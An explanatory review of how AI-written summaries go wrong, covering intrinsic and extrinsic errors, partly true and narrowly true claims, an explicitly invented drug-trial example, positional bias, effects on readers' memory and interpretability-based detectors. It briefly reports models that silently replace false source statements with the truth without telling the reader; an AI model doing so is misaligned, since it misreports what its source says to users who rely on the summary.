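# False premises and partly true claims in AI-written summaries, and how they are detected

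## What a summary can get wrong

People now often use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise news reports, medical notes, scientific papers and contracts. The summaries are usually fluent, but fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. A summary can attach a number to the wrong group, omit the condition under which a finding holds, repeat a mistake from the source (the document being summarised), or add a fact that the source doesn't contain. Separate names for these errors are useful because a test that catches one can miss another.

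### How a model writes a summary

Older programs mostly produced extractive summaries, made of passages copied from the source. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes such a program as going through the source sentence by sentence and deciding whether to include each one. A language model normally writes an abstractive summary, which uses new wording. Given the source and the user's instruction, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the summary is complete. Each choice depends on both the source and the patterns and facts the model learned from its training text. The basic procedure has no separate step that compares a finished sentence with the source.

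Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, had five openly available models compress 35,621 abstracts, most of them from biology and medicine, into very short summaries. In the models' summaries, 33% to 40% of the words and 88% to 93% of the three-word sequences did not occur in the abstract. Researchers who had summarised the same papers by hand reworded even more (46% and 95%). Searching the source for matching phrases is therefore of little use as a check, because a correct sentence may share hardly any phrases with the source. Finding a match doesn't show that a sentence is correct either, since even a sentence made entirely of words from the source can be wrong.

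### Claims, faithfulness and truth

A summary should be checked claim by claim. A claim is a single statement that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence may contain several. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article about an invented company, TechCorp, whose quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A summary sentence in which TechCorp "exceeded analyst expectations" with revenue of $2.1 billion is right about the revenue and wrong about the expectations.

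Splitting sentences into claims takes care. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until the reader knows who was 25 and when. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, would first expand it into the statement that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The splitting must also preserve hedges. Liu and colleagues point out that "X is likely true" and "X is true" are different claims.

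A claim is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true, so it can be either one without the other. Rashkin and colleagues test for faithfulness by putting "According to the source" in front of the claim and asking whether an ordinary reader would agree with the result. The test deliberately leaves the source's accuracy to a separate check.

Researchers don't always use these words consistently. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish "factual" from "faithful", but they note that other researchers treat the source itself as the "fact", which makes the two words mean the same thing. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues expect a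 summarisation researcher to call that reply a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage, and a general question-answering researcher to call it correct.

Most researchers base their definition of "supports" on entailment. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. A source should entail its summary, but the reverse is rarely true because a summary leaves things out. In practice, evaluators often accept a weaker standard, which is that a person who read the source would conclude that the claim is very probably true.

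People can disagree about how much outside knowledge a reader may use when checking a summary against its source. If a source gives the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes), a reader can conclude that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only by adding the times and knowing that these three films make up the trilogy. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected green jackets and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf knows that these mean the same thing. The paper classifies such sentences as Out-Dependent, meaning that the source entails them only when combined with outside knowledge.

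A claim in a summary can be faithful to its source, factual, both, or neither. An example from Ji and colleagues can illustrate all four cases. The US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One article might give this year correctly while another misprints it as 2021. A summary of the first article is both faithful and factual if it says 2019, and neither if it says 2021. A summary of the second is faithful but not factual if it says 2021, and factual but not faithful if it says 2019.

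| | Article gives 2019 | Article misprints 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary gives 2019 | Faithful and factual | Factual but unfaithful |
| Summary gives 2021 | Neither | Faithful but not factual |

Most research on summaries falls in the left-hand column. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, built test items by inserting descriptions into correct summaries of news articles. For example, they would describe Belfast as either "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, or "a city in America", which is false; neither description was in the article. They assumed that the articles were correct, and they note in a footnote that no summary in their data can therefore be both faithful and false. Ding and colleagues likewise assume that source and world knowledge never contradict each other. Their definitions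 need this assumption because, in standard logic, contradictory statements entail everything, so if source and knowledge conflicted, any sentence would count as following from them.

Real sources contain mistakes. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies models that replace a false statement in a source with the truth without telling the reader. The result is factual but unfaithful to the source, like the 2019 summary of the misprinted article.

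### Errors that contradict and errors that add

The most common way of sorting unfaithful content comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An error is intrinsic if the summary misuses material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that is not in the source. In one of the paper's examples, a news article reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. One model called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error because both Khan and the office of mayor appear in the article. Another model dated the election to 2016, which is correct but still extrinsic because the article does not give the year.

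Later writers usually define the two types differently. In the survey by Ji and colleagues, intrinsic errors contradict the source, and extrinsic errors are statements that cannot be confirmed or refuted from it. The two definitions mostly agree, but not on Khan's false title. Nothing in the article rules out that he had once been mayor, so the error is intrinsic under the definition of Maynez and colleagues and extrinsic under a strict reading of Ji and colleagues. Counts of the two types from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

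Maynez and colleagues also made the first large count. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four one-sentence summaries by models of the time and a reference summary, which was the opening sentence a BBC journalist had written for the article. Three trained annotators marked every unfaithful stretch of words. Between 73% and 79% of the models' summaries contained at least one word that all three had marked. So did 77% of the journalists' sentences, because journalists introduce a story with background that the rest of the article lacks. The models had learned from sentences of this kind. But they misused what the article did contain more often than the journalists, with intrinsic errors in 17% to 20% of their summaries, against 7% of the human ones.

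The annotators then looked up whether the models' unfaithful summaries were true, and over 90% of the extrinsic errors were also false. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) found that about 30% of the names and other entities in its model's summaries had no support in the source, but more than half of those were true. The two results are closer than they look, because Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true, while the later study judged each entity separately.

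These figures come from small models that few people would use now. In the 2025 data of Ding and colleagues, which cover 2,044 summary sentences, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences contained unfaithful statements, and about 9% of sentences across all the models were Out-Dependent. The drop from more than 70% is partly due to counting sentences instead of whole summaries, and partly to the task, since training on the BBC data had led the older models to add things, but the improvement is still large.

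The 2020 study's lasting contributions are its vocabulary and a finding about measurement. Scores from a program that estimated entailment correlated better with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness (0.43) than did scores from ROUGE, the standard count of words shared with a reference summary (0.16 to 0.20). Entailment has been central to automatic checking ever since.

Newer lists of errors are more detailed. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten types in its instructions for a language model that judges financial summaries. They include attaching a fact to the wrong entity, dropping a negation, inventing a cause, merging separate claims and omitting a qualifier. Omitting a qualifier doesn't fit well into either of the two older categories, because the resulting sentence may neither contradict the source outright nor add anything to it.

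### An example: the Tensol trial

The differences are easiest to see side by side in one short text. The source below, its company and its drug are invented. A placebo is a dummy tablet, and blood pressure is measured in mmHg (millimetres of mercury).

> Marlin Pharma tested the tablet Tensol on 240 adults for 12 weeks. In people under 60, blood pressure fell 4 mmHg more on Tensol than on placebo. In older people, it fell no more on Tensol than on placebo. Eleven people on Tensol and 4 on placebo reported dizziness. Because high blood pressure causes headaches, patients will notice when the tablet works.

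We assume the trial went as described, so only the last sentence of the source is in doubt. A model returns a five-sentence summary.

| | Sentence | Faithful? | Factual? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Marlin tested Tensol on 240 adults for 12 weeks. | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| B | Eleven people on placebo reported dizziness. | No | No | Partly true claim |
| C | Tensol lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg. | Disputed | Under conditions it omits | Narrowly true claim |
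| D | Patients will notice when Tensol works, since high blood pressure causes headaches. | Yes | No | False premise |
| E | High blood pressure is a leading risk factor for stroke. | No | Yes | Added material |

Sentence B is a partly true claim. Eleven people did report dizziness, and there was a placebo group, but the eleven were taking Tensol. Although every word of B is in the source, the way B combines them makes readers think that dizziness was common on the placebo and hides a possible side effect of the drug.

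Sentence C is narrowly true, meaning that it holds only under conditions it does not state. It is roughly right for a patient of 45 but wrong for a patient of 70, because Tensol did no better than placebo in that age group. C also leaves out the comparison with placebo. The 4 mmHg is the difference between the Tensol and placebo groups, so if blood pressure also fell on placebo, it fell by more than 4 mmHg on Tensol.

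Whether C is faithful depends on which rules the evaluator follows. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs evaluators to accept a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and to reject doubtful cases. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) explicitly has evaluators check whether the summary overgeneralises or distorts scope. C would fail under both. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) is more lenient and allows a sentence to omit details and use broader terms as long as it keeps the original meaning. Under these guidelines, one annotator could pass C by treating age as an omitted detail, while another could fail it for changing the meaning.

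Sentence D passes the "According to the source" test, but it rests on a false premise, an untrue assumption in the source. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and the best evidence indicates that it does not cause headaches, according to the American Heart Association's *What are the Symptoms of High Blood Pressure?* There is a narrow exception, which a doctor explains in Rush University Medical Center's *High Blood Pressure Myths*: when headaches do occur, the pressure may already have reached a severe and possibly life-threatening level. An ordinary patient therefore can't use headaches to judge whether a tablet is working, and someone who believed D might take their absence as a sign of success and stop measuring. Because D is faithful to its source, it counts as neither an intrinsic nor an extrinsic error, even though it is false. The fact-checking by Maynez and colleagues would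 not have caught it either, because they checked only the summaries that annotators had already marked as unfaithful.

Sentence E has the opposite problem. It is true, and the American Heart Association page contains almost the same words, but it is not faithful because the source has nothing about strokes. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Maynez and colleagues would call E a factual hallucination, which they were willing to accept if it made for a better summary. Ding and colleagues would label it Out-Dependent, a category separate from both faithful and unfaithful sentences. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if the chosen reference makes it false, so with the Tensol article as the reference, the status of E is most naturally "unknown".

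## Accurate and inaccurate claims in the same summary

A model that rarely makes errors can still produce many summaries that contain one. Ding and colleagues found unfaithful statements in about 6% of GPT-5's sentences. If each sentence had an independent 6% chance of being unfaithful, 46% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence (1 − 0.94¹⁰), and about three quarters of those would contain only one. Real errors probably cluster in summaries of difficult documents, which would lower the 46%, but most of the faulty summaries would still be largely correct.

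A single claim can also be partly true, like sentence B in the Tensol example, which has the right number of dizzy people but puts them on the wrong tablet. A plain fabrication matches nothing in the source. *LEMON* (2026), a paper on detecting misbehaviour in language models, contains examples of both. One news article gave only the start and end of an airport worker's shift, and a small model made up that he had been working overtime, that he was reportedly exhausted and that Alaska Airlines was investigating. Another small model, writing up a data record for the restaurant Finch & Fork, gave it outdoor seating and a romantic ambience, although the record marked both as false. Those claims have the right restaurant and categories but the wrong values.

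A reader can detect the fabrication by searching the airport article for "overtime" and finding nothing. The words of sentence B all appear in its source, so to find that error the reader has to work out who took what. An editor can use the source to correct a partly true claim, but has to delete a fabricated one.

Some cases are hard to classify. An article in the same paper listed 30 Grammy nominations for the musician B.B. King, and a model wrote that he was a "15-time Grammy winner". The language model used as the judge marked this as a conflict with the article. But the claim adds a number that the article lacks and doesn't contradict it, since a musician can have 30 nominations and 15 wins.

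### Correct parts joined wrongly

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors by which part of a statement is wrong. It uses the idea from linguistics that a statement describes an event or relation, names its participants and may add circumstances such as time and place. Any of these can be wrong while the rest is right. Other errors arise between statements, when a pronoun refers to the wrong person or a connecting word asserts a cause or an order of events that the source doesn't give. The Tensol article can illustrate each of these errors.

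| Error | FRANK type | Example | In the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong event or relation | Relation error | In people under 60, blood pressure rose 4 mmHg more on Tensol than on placebo. | It fell |
| Swapped entity or number | Entity error | Four people on Tensol reported dizziness. | Eleven did; the four were on placebo |
| Wrong time or place | Circumstance error | Marlin tested Tensol on 240 adults for 12 months. | 12 weeks |
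| Wrong reference | Coreference error | In older people, Tensol did no better than placebo. Eleven of them reported dizziness. | No ages for the eleven |
| Invented cause or order | Discourse link error | Eleven people on Tensol reported dizziness because their blood pressure had fallen. | No cause for the dizziness |
| Two statements fused | None | Marlin tested Tensol on 240 adults under 60. | The 240 included older people |

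FRANK has two further types, for content that is not in the article at all and for sentences too ungrammatical to mean anything.

Checking a summary claim by claim can miss an invented cause. Splitting the example at "because" gives two statements, that eleven people on Tensol reported dizziness and that their blood pressure had fallen. The first is correct and the second is at least plausible, but neither includes the causal link, which is the mistake. Summaries of conversations have related problems. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists turns reported in the wrong order and questions rewritten as statements. For example, a colleague who asked whether to delay a launch might appear to have proposed the delay.

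FRANK has no category for fusion, so an annotator using it would probably label the fused example an entity error. Newer lists cover fusion. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a paper on checklists for language models that judge summaries, includes a check for separate items, people or events merged into one, or one split into several. A revised version of the checklist combines this with the check on causes and timing, since both concern how a summary links things. *InFi-Check* (2026) keeps the FRANK types but creates its artificial coreference errors by merging sentences. The lists differ partly because fusion is a way of producing an error, and the result can be a wrong entity, reference or cause.

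Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators judge every sentence of 2,250 summaries by models of the time to find out how common each type of error was. Of these, 1,250 summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles and 1,000 summarised BBC articles. Sixty percent of the summaries contained at least one error. Entity and coreference errors were the most frequent in the CNN and Daily Mail set. The BBC summaries were a single sentence each, so they could not contain errors between sentences. Their most frequent errors were content from outside the article and entity errors.

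Only about 1% of the errors fitted none of the types. But even when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error was only moderate (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the shares of individual types are rough. The better models in the study made fewer errors inside statements, but wrong references and wrong links made up a larger share of their remaining errors. A plausible explanation is that getting a link right requires attention to at least two sentences of the source, rather than the one needed for a name.

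### Why models make these errors

One cause is the summaries used to train older models. The BBC journalists' opening sentences include background that the articles do not support, so a model trained on them learns to give a person's title, age or home town even when the article does not. The model supplies a likely detail instead, which often results in a partly true claim about a real person, such as the one that gave Sadiq Khan a false title.

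The FRANK data allow a rough test of this explanation, because Pagnoni and colleagues included the pointer-generator network, which can copy words directly from the source, in both collections. Its summaries contained errors for 26% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles and more than 96% of the BBC articles. The training summaries can't account for the whole difference, since the BBC sentences also require far more rewording, and the model often copied whole sentences from the CNN and Daily Mail articles.

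*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) used three automatic scores to examine training collections rather than models. In a preliminary test on the FRANK data, all three scores generally did worst on errors in how statements were connected, so a clean-up that relied on them would tend to leave wrongly joined claims in place. Today's large models can summarise without being trained specifically on any one news collection, so noisy training summaries explain the older results better than the current ones.

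Compression is a second cause, and it applies to any model. A writer can shorten a text by cutting words from a sentence, which can drop a condition, or by fusing sentences, which can also attach a fact to the wrong subject. *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) had people judge the output of five systems, concentrating on fused sentences. Incorrect facts appeared in 38.3% of the outputs, and 21.6% were ungrammatical. The systems often just joined chunks of the original sentences.

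To fuse two sentences accurately, a writer has to know which expressions in them refer to the same thing. In the Tensol article, "240 adults" and "people under 60" overlap but are not the same group, and a writer who treats them as one produces the fused error in the table. *Understanding Points of Correspondence between Sentences for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) tested whether several summarisers could combine two sentences into one. To count as a fusion, an output had to contain at least two content words found only in the first sentence and at least two found only in the second. Fusion was difficult even for systems that did well at ordinary summarisation.

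Older systems mostly avoided the problem because they rarely fused sentences. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) reports that 6% of a pointer-generator model's sentences were fused, compared with 32% in human abstracts. There is no comparable figure for current models. Lyu and Ke's counts show that current models reword much more freely, which probably means they also fuse more, though a model can reword one sentence without drawing on another.

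### Position in long inputs

Length adds a further difficulty, because models tend to use the middle of a long input less than its beginning and end. A model that writes about a passage it has processed poorly is likely to get details wrong. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, using six collections and summaries by GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models from 2024. Most inputs were five documents or one paper divided into five sections.

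Wan and colleagues measured how faithful summaries were to documents at different positions in the input. They matched each summary sentence with the document that supported it best and used only that score. Scoring the whole summary against each document would have understated its faithfulness, because a summary of five sentences, each a perfect account of a different document, would look only 20% faithful to any one of them. On four of the six collections, the results mostly formed a U, with summaries more faithful to the first and last documents than to those in the middle. Mixtral models favoured the beginning, however, and on a collection with 100 documents per input, Gemini 1.5 Pro did best in the middle.

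The U could arise because the middle sections of a paper are harder to summarise. To separate the effect of position from that of content, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the same documents again in different orders, with the most important ones first, in the middle or last. The figures are faithfulness scores in per cent.

| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
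|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews (news) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay (100 documents) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

These results support a position effect, but not a consistent penalty for the middle. Placing the important documents in the middle gave the lowest score on MultiNews and MultiXScience and the highest on the two sets of papers. Wan and colleagues report that middle placement changed the scores most on average, by 4.3 points, but that average counts gains and losses alike. SummHay had by far the largest spread, with the score rising by 21.9 points when the important documents were moved from the beginning to the end. The researchers suggest that models shift their focus to the end when the input is very long. When they added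 documents one at a time, faithfulness on the two sets of papers fell and then recovered, which fits this explanation.

The scores come from MiniCheck, an automatic checker. When the team tested it against human labels, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items) was 63.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Differences of a point or two in the table therefore mean little. The U-shaped pattern is better evidence because it appeared across several models and collections.

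Simple remedies had mixed success. Asking GPT-4o to focus on one part of the input helped somewhat, though the improvement was not always in that part. Summarising each document separately and then merging the summaries made the result less faithful overall, perhaps because each merge is another chance to combine information incorrectly.

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had five models summarise what sets of two to ten documents reported on a given subtopic, and found that errors were more likely towards the end of the summaries. They reported that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated, but they counted every point that failed to match an expected point on the subtopic, so a true but irrelevant or very general statement counted as a hallucination. When they examined more than 700 points by hand, most of the errors were of this kind.

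### Errors in newer models

Recent evaluations also find accurate and inaccurate claims in the same summary. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 200 completed clinical trials for healthcare providers, for patients, and for the insurers and other bodies that pay for treatment, which produced 1,800 summaries. Williams gave the models a structured record of each trial and told them to use only that record and to acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness.

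The models scored worst on unsupported claims, averaging 1.55, and next worst on factual accuracy (2.29), which covered numerical results such as effect sizes and percentages. They scored 2.71 on balanced reporting of good and bad findings and 2.73 on the handling of statistical claims. The models could thus convey a trial's statistics fairly well and, in the same 200-word summary, make claims that the trial's record did not support.

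An average of 1.55 on this scale means that at least 45% of the scored outputs received the lowest mark, even if none received a 3. In an earlier study that Williams cites, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from medical summaries and found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one, far below 45%. The tasks and the standards of support differed, and the single annotator may have applied a strict definition of "unsupported". Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment program, but on the 51 annotated outputs its scores had practically no correlation with the annotator's marks for unsupported claims (−0.06), so they can't show how common such claims were in the other 1,749.

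*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison of human-written summaries with those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The source texts included very long documents, groups of news articles, science reporting and European laws in 24 languages. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher for coherence.

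The half-point gap is fairly small, and ratings don't measure how many claims were wrong. Crowd workers may also struggle to check every detail against a very long document. But the result held when the five models acted as judges, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues split the summaries into claims and checked them against outside sources, the human summaries again scored higher, particularly on claims that required reasoning or synthesis, where a writer has to combine facts from different places. The models also compressed the source less and followed its order more closely than the human writers did, which suggests that they combine facts less than people do.

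Errors are hard to notice when a summary is more coherent but less faithful, and asking the model again may not expose them. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, models answered each request ten times. When a summary of financial texts full of easily confused names was wrong, an automatic comparison grouped all ten versions as having the same meaning in 99% of cases. On ambiguous trivia questions, this happened in only 39% of the wrong cases. The comparison was coarse and could have grouped two summaries that differed only in one company's name. A finer measure of similarity distinguished GPT-5.4's good and bad financial summaries to some extent (0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Human checkers also miss such errors. *Averaging Bias* confirmed swapped entities and distorted events in summaries that annotators had passed as faithful.

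### What readers remember

An unnoticed error can replace something the reader knew. Sim, Eiger and Kohno demonstrated this with summaries of video in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026). They used two animated clips, about 25 seconds long, of a red car approaching a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The clips were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

They first had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 factual summaries of the clips. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), every summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes, and 60% added material, such as extra pedestrians or vehicles. Nineteen of the 20 left out the collision. The test used only two clips, two models and one prompt, so the results can't be generalised to other video summaries, let alone to summaries of documents.

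In the main experiment, 328 adults watched one of the clips and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later. The researchers had edited the AI-written summaries so that some matched the clip and others had the wrong sign, which FRANK would class as an error within a single statement. Participants then answered 12 questions with two options each. Of those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who had read a misleading one, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Of all participants, 96.6% correctly recalled whether the scene took place by day or by night, so they had not forgotten it as a whole. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that telling participants an AI had written the summary made no difference.

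Every participant read a summary, so the 39-point gap may include some help from the accurate version as well as harm from the misleading one. Correct surrounding text may well make a false detail more believable, but this experiment can't establish that because it didn't compare a mostly correct summary with a wholly false one.

Evidence on written sources is similar. In an earlier experiment that PsyPost describes, participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Some then read an honest or a misleading AI summary of it, and others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot. One of the researchers told the Deccan Herald that those who got the misleading summaries or chats retained less of the article's true content and were less confident about what they did remember. A reader can go back and check a document, which a witness to an accident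 usually can't do, but has a reason to check only if they suspect a mistake.

General scepticism may not be enough. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries were the stronger influence on their decisions about twice as often as participants believed, and often swayed people who had marked them as unhelpful.

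## Material that does not come from the source

Added material is content in a summary that the source does not support. It can be false, like the overtime that the small model invented for an airport worker. It can also be a true fact, background that helps a reader understand the source, or text that has no place in a summary. A summary of the Tensol article could contain each kind.

| Kind | Example | Status |
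|---|---|---|
| False addition | High blood pressure is rare in people over 60. | Untrue, and not in the article |
| True addition | High blood pressure is a leading risk factor for stroke. | True, but not in the article |
| Addition that interprets the source | The trial was too small and too short to show whether Tensol prevents strokes. | Follows from the article's figures, but only with some medical knowledge |
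| Irrelevant text | Subscribe to our newsletter for more health news. | Not part of the article |

Software that fetches an article may also pick up menus, cookie notices and advertisements from the page around it, and the model may then include them in its summary. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, stripped headers, footers and navigation menus from each page before comparing it with a summary. Without that step, a checker (a program that decides whether the source supports a claim) could find a summary's sentence about a newsletter in its copy of the page and pass it as faithful. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) therefore uses a separate relevancy score, which compares an answer with the question and penalises digressions and boilerplate.

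To classify a claim, an evaluator has to check both where it came from and whether it is correct. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does this for answers about places. It labels claims that draw on the supplied brief "brief-true" or "brief-false", correct claims from outside the brief "recall", and false, invented or uncheckable outside claims "hallucination". If an outside claim conflicts with the brief, the brief takes precedence, so even a true correction would count as a hallucination.

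### Stored knowledge and the text in front of the model

A model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, hold the facts it learned. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and feed-forward networks then transform the result. Researchers regard the feed-forward networks as the main store of learned facts. Both components add their output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, from which the model computes the probability of each possible next word. Information from the source is therefore combined with stored knowledge, and the two can raise the probability of different words. When the article omits a detail, such as a title, the model can supply it from stored knowledge.

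When a source text openly contradicts what a model learned in training, the model often follows the text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an experiment on six models in which placing an unrelated passage before a question the model could normally answer made it disregard the learned answer in over 60% of cases. In another experiment the paper cites, when fluent text contradicted what models had learned, they followed the text 96% of the time. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B was given medical evidence in which the word "toaster" replaced the name of a treatment. After about six mentions, the model's internal representation of "toaster" looked like that of a real treatment. These results suggest that learned knowledge gets into summaries mostly by filling gaps in the source, and less often by replacing what the source says.

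Stored knowledge also helps a model understand a source. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the familiar names in documents with fictitious ones and found that models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned less accurately about the altered documents. Documents that mixed real and fictitious names could be even harder, though accuracy partly recovered once more than half of the names were fictitious. A model that ignored its stored knowledge might add less outside material to a summary, but it would probably also understand the source less well.

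### Looking inside the model

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for this competition inside Llama-2-7B, a small open model. They used answers and summaries that human annotators had checked for unsupported content, and computed two scores for each word:

- The external context score compares the model's internal representation of the word with those of the source words to which an attention head gave most weight.
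- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changed the model's prediction of the next word. "Parametric" refers to the weights.

In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the context score was lower on average for responses with unsupported content. In the later layers, the knowledge score was higher. To test whether these differences caused the unsupported content, the researchers took faithful responses, added noise to the heads that copy information and amplified the feed-forward networks they suspected. Both changes reduced the probability of the faithful text more than the same changes did elsewhere in the model. The heads had usually attended to the relevant passage, but the model lost the information later.

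Sun and colleagues used the finding to build a detector that computes a score, H = αK − βC. K is the sum of the knowledge scores from the suspect networks, C is the sum of the context scores from the copying heads, and α and β are positive weights. A high H means a response probably contains unsupported content. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.75 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for the larger Llama-2-13B. It beat most rival methods, some narrowly.

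The later *InterpDetect* (2025) keeps the two scores and tries to make them more practical. In *TPA*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider two sources of influence too few. They divide each word's probability among seven, including the user's question, the words the model has already written and a final rescaling step. They also average the contributions by part of speech, since heavy reliance on stored knowledge is normal for "the" but suspicious for a name. Their detector scored 0.79 and 0.87 on the same two Llama models, but the warning signs differed between models. A large contribution from the rescaling step to numerals pointed to unsupported content in Llama-2-7B but to faithful content in Llama-2-13B.

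Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, dispute the idea that too much stored knowledge causes the errors. They studied citations in long reports by two Llama models and found that correct citations were associated with stronger feed-forward activity. They suggest that stored knowledge can confirm what the model reads, and that errors arise when the two are poorly coordinated. Their best detector for the larger model scored 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the two ReDeEP scores, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. A wrong citation is also a different error from an unsupported claim, so the result limits the earlier explanation without refuting it.

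Individual components don't have fixed roles either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that heads which favour the text can switch to favouring stored knowledge when the degree of conflict between the two changes slightly. These detection studies used models with at most 13 billion weights, because researchers need access to a model's internals. Long documents are also an obstacle. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that ReDeEP has to store a table of attention values that quadruples in size each time the text's length doubles.

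### Sentences that need outside knowledge

Detecting additions also requires a rule for deciding what the source supports. Ding and colleagues give one in VeriGray, the data set behind the GPT-5 figures given earlier. Let D be the source, E the reader's knowledge of the world, and s a sentence of the summary. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", ¬s means that s is false, and D ∪ E is the source and world knowledge taken together.

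| Class | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, with a match in D for each event, relation and state in s | The source states it, perhaps in other words |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, without such a match | It follows from the source, which does not state it |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s and D ∪ E ⊨ s | It follows only if the reader adds outside knowledge |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and D ∪ E ⊭ s | The source leaves it open, and outside knowledge does not establish it |
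| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The source rules it out |

Two more labels, Ambiguous and No-Fact, cover the remaining sentences. Ambiguous sentences fit different classes depending on how they are read. No-Fact sentences, such as an offer to tell the user more, make no checkable claims.

In the golf example, the article mentions Jack Nicklaus's record as the youngest wearer of a green jacket, set in 1963, and his sixth jacket, from 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. The reasoning has three steps:

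1. From D, Nicklaus had collected six green jackets by 1986.
2. From E, a green jacket goes to the winner of the Masters.
3. From D and E together, Nicklaus had won the Masters six times.

Without the second step, a reader can't connect the jackets to the tournaments, so the source does not entail the sentence (D ⊭ s). The sentence does follow once that step is added, so its class is Out-Dependent. The annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each label of this kind, and here they cited Wikipedia's article on the Augusta National Golf Club.

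The definition is unclear at the boundary because Ding and colleagues count knowledge of the language as part of the source, not as part of E. "She took the throne" entails that she became queen, since any English speaker knows the idiom. A golfer might also say that "he took the green jacket" entails that he won the Masters, but many English speakers don't know that phrase.

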